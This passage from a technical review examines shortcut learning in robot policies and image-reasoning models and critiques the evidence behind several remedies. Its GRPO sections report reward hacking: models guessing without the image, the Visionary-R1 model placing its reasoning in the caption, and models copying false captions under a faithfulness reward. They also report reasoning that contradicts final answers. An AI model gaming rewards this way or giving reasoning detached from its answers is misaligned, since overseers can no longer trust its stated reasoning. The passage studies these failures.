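where η is the learning rate, L_action is the loss on the robot's movements, L_task is the classifier's loss and w sets the strength of the scrubbing. The minus sign before w pushes the visual features in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. As the features keep shifting, the instruction becomes the steadier guide to the task.

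The table shows results before and after scrubbing. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older VLM inside it.

| Cue and policy | Success on crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Success on training pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera angle, SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| Camera angle, π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| Camera angle, π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| Simulated background, π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
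| Simulated background, π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| Cup colour and towel, real robot, SmolVLA-V1 | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

In most rows, the changes are too large to be due to chance, though the real-robot result comes from a single training run with 40 crossed trials. Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly by its effect on crossed trials, so a developer would need crossed trials to tune the method. They tested only pairs of tasks, and a robot that handles hundreds of tasks may behave differently.

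Scrubbing made the policy rely less on the cue but left the cue in the visual features, from which a simple classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task. Forcing the policy to attend less to the image was a poor substitute for scrubbing. It worked fairly well for SmolVLA, but π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68%, even though over 90% of its measured attention went to language.

In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) instead direct a robot policy's attention to the relevant parts of the image. They trained a separate network to produce masks marking the robot and the objects that matter for an instruction. While the policy trains, an extra loss penalises differences between its attention and these masks. The policy still sees the whole image during training, and it runs without the masks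 afterwards.

On eight simulated tasks, π0.5's average success rate rose from 41% to 71% with unrelated objects on the table and from 83% to 88% without them. On five real-robot tasks, the average rose from 27% to 53% with distractions and from 60% to 69% without. The policy's attention also matched human-drawn masks far better, but this is weak evidence compared with the success rates, because the extra loss trains the policy to do almost exactly that.

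These gains show greater resistance to clutter, which is not quite the same as removing a shortcut. Sun and colleagues placed the extra objects at random, so no object pointed to a different task, and they did not cross any cues. Their method might also miss some of the shortcuts that Gerigk and colleagues studied. A cup's colour is part of the object the robot has to grasp, so a policy could attend to the right region and still use the colour to choose where to put the cup.

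### Checking that a repair worked

Testing a repaired model requires examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer, such as crossed pairs of cue and answer or cues assigned at random. Results should be reported separately for each group, because an average can hide failures on a group that makes up only 5% of the examples. Testing with the cue alone shows whether the model still responds to it. If the developer tuned the repair on examples that break the correlation, the final test needs new ones.

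Developers should also test the model on a change that the repair did not target. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Its accuracy improved on other unfamiliar backgrounds, including paintings, but only slightly on ImageNet-R, where the main change is in how the objects look. Removing one cue can also lead a model to rely on another. Networks that had relied on colour, for example, used size once colour was gone. A developer could check for this with the clothing images by training with both a square and a tint that predict the label, repairing only the reliance on the square, and then randomising the tint.

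Retraining a classifier to ignore a shortcut should lower its accuracy somewhat on ordinary data, because the shortcut helped there. With the coloured digits, no rule that ignores colour can beat 75%, so most of the fall from 87.4% to 70.8% in the training environments comes from ignoring colour. Robot policies should not have this loss, because the instruction always identifies the task and a policy that follows it should do just as well on the training pairs. π0.5 falls from 97% to 57% on those pairs, so scrubbing has damaged its ability to do the task.

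Training the repaired model several times also matters, because the same method can succeed in one run and fail in another. With the camera-angle cue, scrubbing worked in two of π0.5's three runs, but the shortcut rate stayed at about 90% in the other, so the average of 28% isn't close to the result of any single run.

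## Training image-reasoning models with rewards

Developers rarely have enough worked solutions to teach a reasoning VLM which steps are right, so many use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes its own reasoning, and a program rewards it if the final answer is correct. Any reasoning that ends in the right answer earns the reward, including a guess that doesn't use the image.

### How GRPO compares answers

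The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced for text-only mathematics. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question about the same image several times, often eight.
2. A program gives each answer i a reward R_i, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.
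4. Training makes every word of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose a model answers "Is there a box between the spheres?" eight times, and the right answer is "yes". The rewards below have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

| Number of answers | How the model got there | Reward | Advantage of each |
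| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Compared the positions and answered "yes" | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Guessed "yes" without using the image | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Compared the positions, misread one and answered "no" | 0 | −1.73 |

Each guess earns the same reward as a successful comparison. The guesses total +1.73 and the comparisons total −1.73, so this group of answers teaches the model to guess. Questions whose answer is "no" have the opposite effect. Roughly, training favors guessing overall if "yes" is right more often than the model's comparisons are.

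A model trained with GRPO also learns nothing from a question when all eight of its answers are right, because every advantage is then zero. Once a shortcut reliably solves the easy questions, those questions no longer train the model to examine the image more carefully. This resembles gradient starvation, in which confidently classified examples stop contributing to training.

### Describing the image first

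In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM, on 272,600 questions from 11 datasets. The model learned to write short, uninformative reasoning, which was enough for easy training questions but not for harder new ones. In one example, a GRPO-trained model was asked how many shipments in a stem-and-leaf plot had exactly 56 boxes. It wrote that it needed to look for 56 in the plot, then answered 1 instead of the correct answer, 0.

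Their remedy, released in May 2025, requires a detailed caption of the image before the reasoning. The reward is

R = r_a + r_f + 0.1 r_c,

where r_a rewards a right answer, r_f the required format and r_c an informative caption. To judge the caption, the language part of the same model tries to answer the question from the caption alone. The caption earns its reward if that answer is right.

This reward created new ways to cheat. A model could put its reasoning and answer in the caption, so the instructions for the caption check require rejecting captions that contain explanations or conclusions. Even so, when the penalty for departing from the starting model was small, the model wrote brief reasoning in place of the caption and left the reasoning section empty. With a larger penalty, training collapsed and the model produced long, meaningless text. A penalty that started large and gradually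 shrank avoided both problems.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 61.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% | 82.1% |
| Trained to imitate the right answers | 54.6% | 7.0% | 61.9% | 80.7% |
| Plain GRPO | 61.8% | 20.3% | 54.3% | 78.6% |
| Visionary-R1 | 69.4% | 24.7% | 66.5% | 84.1% |

In a smaller experiment that trained on questions about charts, plain GRPO scored 59.0% on MathVista. Requiring a caption raised this to 62.6%, and also rewarding the caption raised it to 64.6%. With the usual fixed penalty instead of the shrinking one, the full method scored only 60.9%.

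All four benchmarks are standard. Xia and colleagues conclude that plain GRPO led the model to ignore the image, but their evidence is example outputs and weak scores, and careless reading of the image could produce both. A blind test, in which the model answers without the image, would be more direct. Even a useless caption earns the caption reward if the language part can answer the question without the image, as it can for many benchmark questions.

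### Keeping the image away from the reasoner

Ye, Li and colleagues (December 2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, went further and stopped the reasoning model from seeing the image. In their system, VISTA, a text-only language model (the reasoner) receives the question and sends short queries to a VLM (the sensor). The sensor receives the image and the current query, but never the original question or the answer choices. It may report which objects are present, their basic properties and positions, simple activities, written text and counts, and it is supposed to refuse anything that requires inference.

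In one example, the question is whether some men are assembling parts of a building. An ordinary VLM answered "yes", apparently because of the scaffolding and the men's clothes. VISTA's reasoner asked what the men were doing and correctly answered "no".

Ye and colleagues trained only the reasoner, using GRPO with a reward for the right final answer. They began with 2,118 questions that seemed to need at least two visual steps, then discarded any that at least one of three models answered correctly twice without the image. This removed 1,427, or 67%. Random guessing on four-choice questions would have removed about 18%, so many of the discarded questions probably contained textual cues. After setting aside 50 of the rest for validation, they had 641 training questions.

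Their main test was SpuriVerse, a set of about 1,200 questions built around misleading cues in real photographs. Option B was originally the right answer more than 60% of the time, so they shuffled the options because always choosing B would have beaten every system they tested. The table shows results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the VLM. MMVP tests visual details that VLMs often miss, and SeedBench covers everyday scenes.

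| System | SpuriVerse | MMVP | SeedBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLM, answer only | 37.5% | 51.3% | 75.3% |
| VLM with written reasoning | 47.4% | 52.7% | 77.6% |
| VLM after GRPO | 44.5% | 53.3% | 78.0% |
| VISTA before training | 46.3% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| VISTA after training | 53.8% | 50.0% | 76.4% |

VISTA's headline gain of 16.3 points is over the VLM that answers without reasoning. The gain is 6.4 points over the same VLM with written reasoning. VISTA also led the best ordinary version by 6.4 points with Llama-3.2-Vision as the sensor. In a manual check of 30 SpuriVerse questions, VISTA's reasoning avoided the misleading cue in 23 cases and the ordinary VLM's in 13.

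GRPO lowered the ordinary VLM's SpuriVerse score by 2.9 points and slightly raised its other two scores. This is consistent with the model having learned more shortcuts, but the evidence is weak. If training changed a fifth of the model's answers, the 95% interval for the drop would be about ±2.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. The learning rate was also ten times higher for VISTA's reasoner than for the VLM, so the table does not isolate the effect of separating the two parts.

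The refusals account for only part of VISTA's lead. When the sensor answered every query, the trained system scored 51.4% on SpuriVerse, and its SeedBench score rose to 77.3%. Broad questions such as "What is happening here?" give the reasoner more information, but the replies can include the VLM's own assumptions.

Ye and colleagues also prove a bound to explain why a narrow channel between the two parts should reduce overfitting. If the reasoner makes T queries and each has k possible replies, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most √(2T log k). But the loss lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1, and the bound is already 1.18 for one query with two possible replies. It therefore guarantees nothing for any usable version of the system, and the case for VISTA depends on the experiments.

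The sensor remains a weak point, causing 56 of the 100 wrong answers that annotators examined. A sensor that habitually reports four legs on every dog will mislead even a careful reasoner, although the reasoner can sometimes catch the error by querying it differently. VISTA is limited to everyday scenes for now because short factual queries work poorly for reading curves or complicated diagrams.

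### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

A model can also give the right answer after reasoning that supports a different one. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined this in five open reasoning VLMs built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in an Apple study, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They left the images unchanged and added false text, either as a caption before the question, such as "This is an image where the lamp is not above the table", or as a similar statement at the start of the model's reasoning.

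Both changes substantially lowered accuracy on questions about counting and spatial relations. Adding a disclaimer, such as "but I could be wrong", restored some of the lost accuracy. In two models, a false start to the reasoning reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero, and adding "but I think" restored much of it. The models could therefore still identify many of the right answers.

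The commercial models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less accuracy, and their answers matched their reasoning more often. However, the comparison is uneven for false reasoning because the researchers could insert text directly into the open models' reasoning but could only instruct the commercial models to begin their reasoning with it.

Another language model judged whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. In a check with three such judges, all agreed in 89–94% of cases. After a false start, many right answers contradicted the reasoning before them. For example, one model reasoned that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture, then correctly answered "bottom right". The models most resistant to false text also had the most contradictions of this kind.

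Zhao and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but the name overstates what agreement shows. A model that copies a false caption into its reasoning and then gives the matching wrong answer still counts as fully faithful. Agreement also does not show that the reasoning produced the answer. When the researchers made the models skip their reasoning, one model improved on all five main benchmarks, and the other four models lost at most 2.3 points on any benchmark.

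They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 counting and spatial questions. During training, accuracy rose, but agreement between the reasoning and the final answer generally fell, even on questions without false text. This can happen because a correct answer in the required format earns the full reward even if the reasoning supports a different answer.

Data augmentation fixed one of the two problems. During training, 40% of the questions came with a caption or the start of a line of reasoning, half of them true and half false. Including true text matters because a model trained only on false captions could learn to reject every caption. Accuracy with false captions rose almost to normal. Accuracy after a false start to the reasoning improved less, and the reasoning and answers still became less consistent with each other.

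A faithfulness reward kept the model's reasoning consistent with its answers by giving credit only when the answer was right and the reasoning agreed with it. But when Zhao and colleagues combined this reward with the augmented data, the model tended to learn a new shortcut, following whatever text came with the question.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose half of the captions are true. A model that ignores them gets 60% of its answers right, and its reasoning is consistent with 80% of those right answers. A model that copies the captions gets 50% right, and its reasoning always matches its answer.

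| Strategy | Average reward for the answer alone | Average reward when the reasoning must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the caption | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Copy the caption | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When agreement is required, copying becomes the better strategy. Checking each caption against the image would earn more reward than either strategy, but GRPO can reinforce this only if the model already does it at least occasionally. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than between training sets, so small differences between these methods mean little.

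### Does grounded reasoning predict robustness?

Checking each reasoning step against the image might reveal more than checking whether the steps agree with the answer. In March 2026, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues tested this idea in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness* by running eight models on three benchmarks, which involve questions about short videos, navigation through buildings, and household tasks. Object detectors and other vision software checked the claims in each step against the video or camera view. The step grounding rate is the average share of a step's claims that this software confirmed.

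Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the grounding rate correlated at 0.83 with how well accuracy held up on unfamiliar objects, buildings and tasks. Rahman and colleagues call this relationship a behavioural law and argue that grounding is an ability separate from accuracy.

Their own figures give little support to that argument. On all three benchmarks, ranking the models by grounding gives exactly the same order as ranking them by ordinary accuracy. If retention here means accuracy on the unfamiliar test divided by ordinary accuracy, the published scores give the following correlations:

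| Benchmark | Grounding and retention | Ordinary accuracy and retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short videos | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Navigation | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Household tasks | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Ordinary accuracy predicts retention as well as grounding does and is much easier to measure. Rahman and colleagues give correlations of 0.81–0.85 for grounding on the separate benchmarks, so they may calculate retention differently. They also report that when two models were within one point of each other in accuracy, the one with better grounding always lost less. But InternVL2-7B and Video-LLaVA were less than a point apart, and InternVL2-7B lost more on all three benchmarks despite its better grounding.

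The 24 results also come from only eight models, so they are far from independent, and all eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Better models in the study tended to have both better-grounded reasoning and smaller losses, but this does not show that training a model to ground its steps would make it more robust.

### Giving more credit to steps that return to the image

*RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method based on a similar idea. Plain GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, whether or not the model was using the image when it wrote that word. RECAP measures how much of the model's attention falls on the image as it writes each word, and counts a sharp rise above the average for the previous 16 words as a visual revisit.

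The reward for the final answer then passes back through the text, shrinking a little at each word. The factor at word t is

γ_t = γ_base + β(γ_max − γ_base) r_t,

where r_t runs from 0 to 1 and measures the strength of the revisit. The other quantities are fixed settings, with γ_max below 1. The reward shrinks less at a revisit, so the words leading up to it receive more credit. Blocking attention to the image at the strongest revisits lowered accuracy by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 1.2 points at randomly chosen other moments, so the revisits do seem to matter.

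Kang and colleagues also tested the effect of pasting a small, unrelated icon into a corner of each picture, which does not change the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of whether models give answers that the image does not support. VPPO is an earlier method that uses visual signals to adjust the weight of each word.

| Training method | Original images | With an icon | Relative robustness |
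| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 62.8% | 58.9% | 93.8% |
| VPPO | 64.2% | 60.0% | 93.5% |
| RECAP | 66.6% | 63.2% | 94.9% |

With the icons, RECAP lost 3.4 points and GRPO lost 3.9, so most of RECAP's lead was already there without them. The test is therefore weak evidence that RECAP makes a model better at ignoring irrelevant content. The icons were also much easier to ignore than distractors that suggest a particular wrong answer. RECAP credits the model for returning to the image, but this does not ensure that the model returns to the right part of it. On questions with a prominent but irrelevant object, RECAP sometimes made the model attend to that object too much, which accounted for about 15% of its remaining errors.

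### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main assumption | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caption and caption reward | Longer answers, and a check of each caption in training | Words can capture what the question needs | Questions that need no caption |
| Separate sensor and reasoner | About seven exchanges per question | Short factual queries are enough | The sensor's errors and habits |
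| True and false text in training | Generating the text | The model can learn which text to trust | Reasoning that contradicts the answer |
| Faithfulness reward | A check of each answer in training | Agreement is a sign of good reasoning | Reasoning and answers that are wrong together |
| RECAP | About 5% more training time | Attention shows when the model uses the image | Prominent irrelevant objects |

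VISTA has the best evidence of reducing reliance on visual shortcuts, because its main test consists of questions with misleading cues and it beats ordinary VLMs by a fairly large margin. However, its repeated queries make it slow, and it is unsuitable for many charts and diagrams. Captions are a simpler option for those, but the evidence for them is higher general accuracy, which a model can achieve without relying less on shortcuts.

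Of these remedies, only RECAP was tested on an image change that leaves the correct answer the same. Visionary-R1's results come from standard benchmarks, and the Apple study changed only the text. VISTA was scored on SpuriVerse, which contains misleading cues, but that score does not show whether adding or removing a cue would change the model's answer to a given question. Distract-Bench would be a useful next test, since reasoning VLMs lost more accuracy on it than their base models did. Training one base model several times with plain GRPO and several times with each remedy would show which remedies reduce that extra loss.
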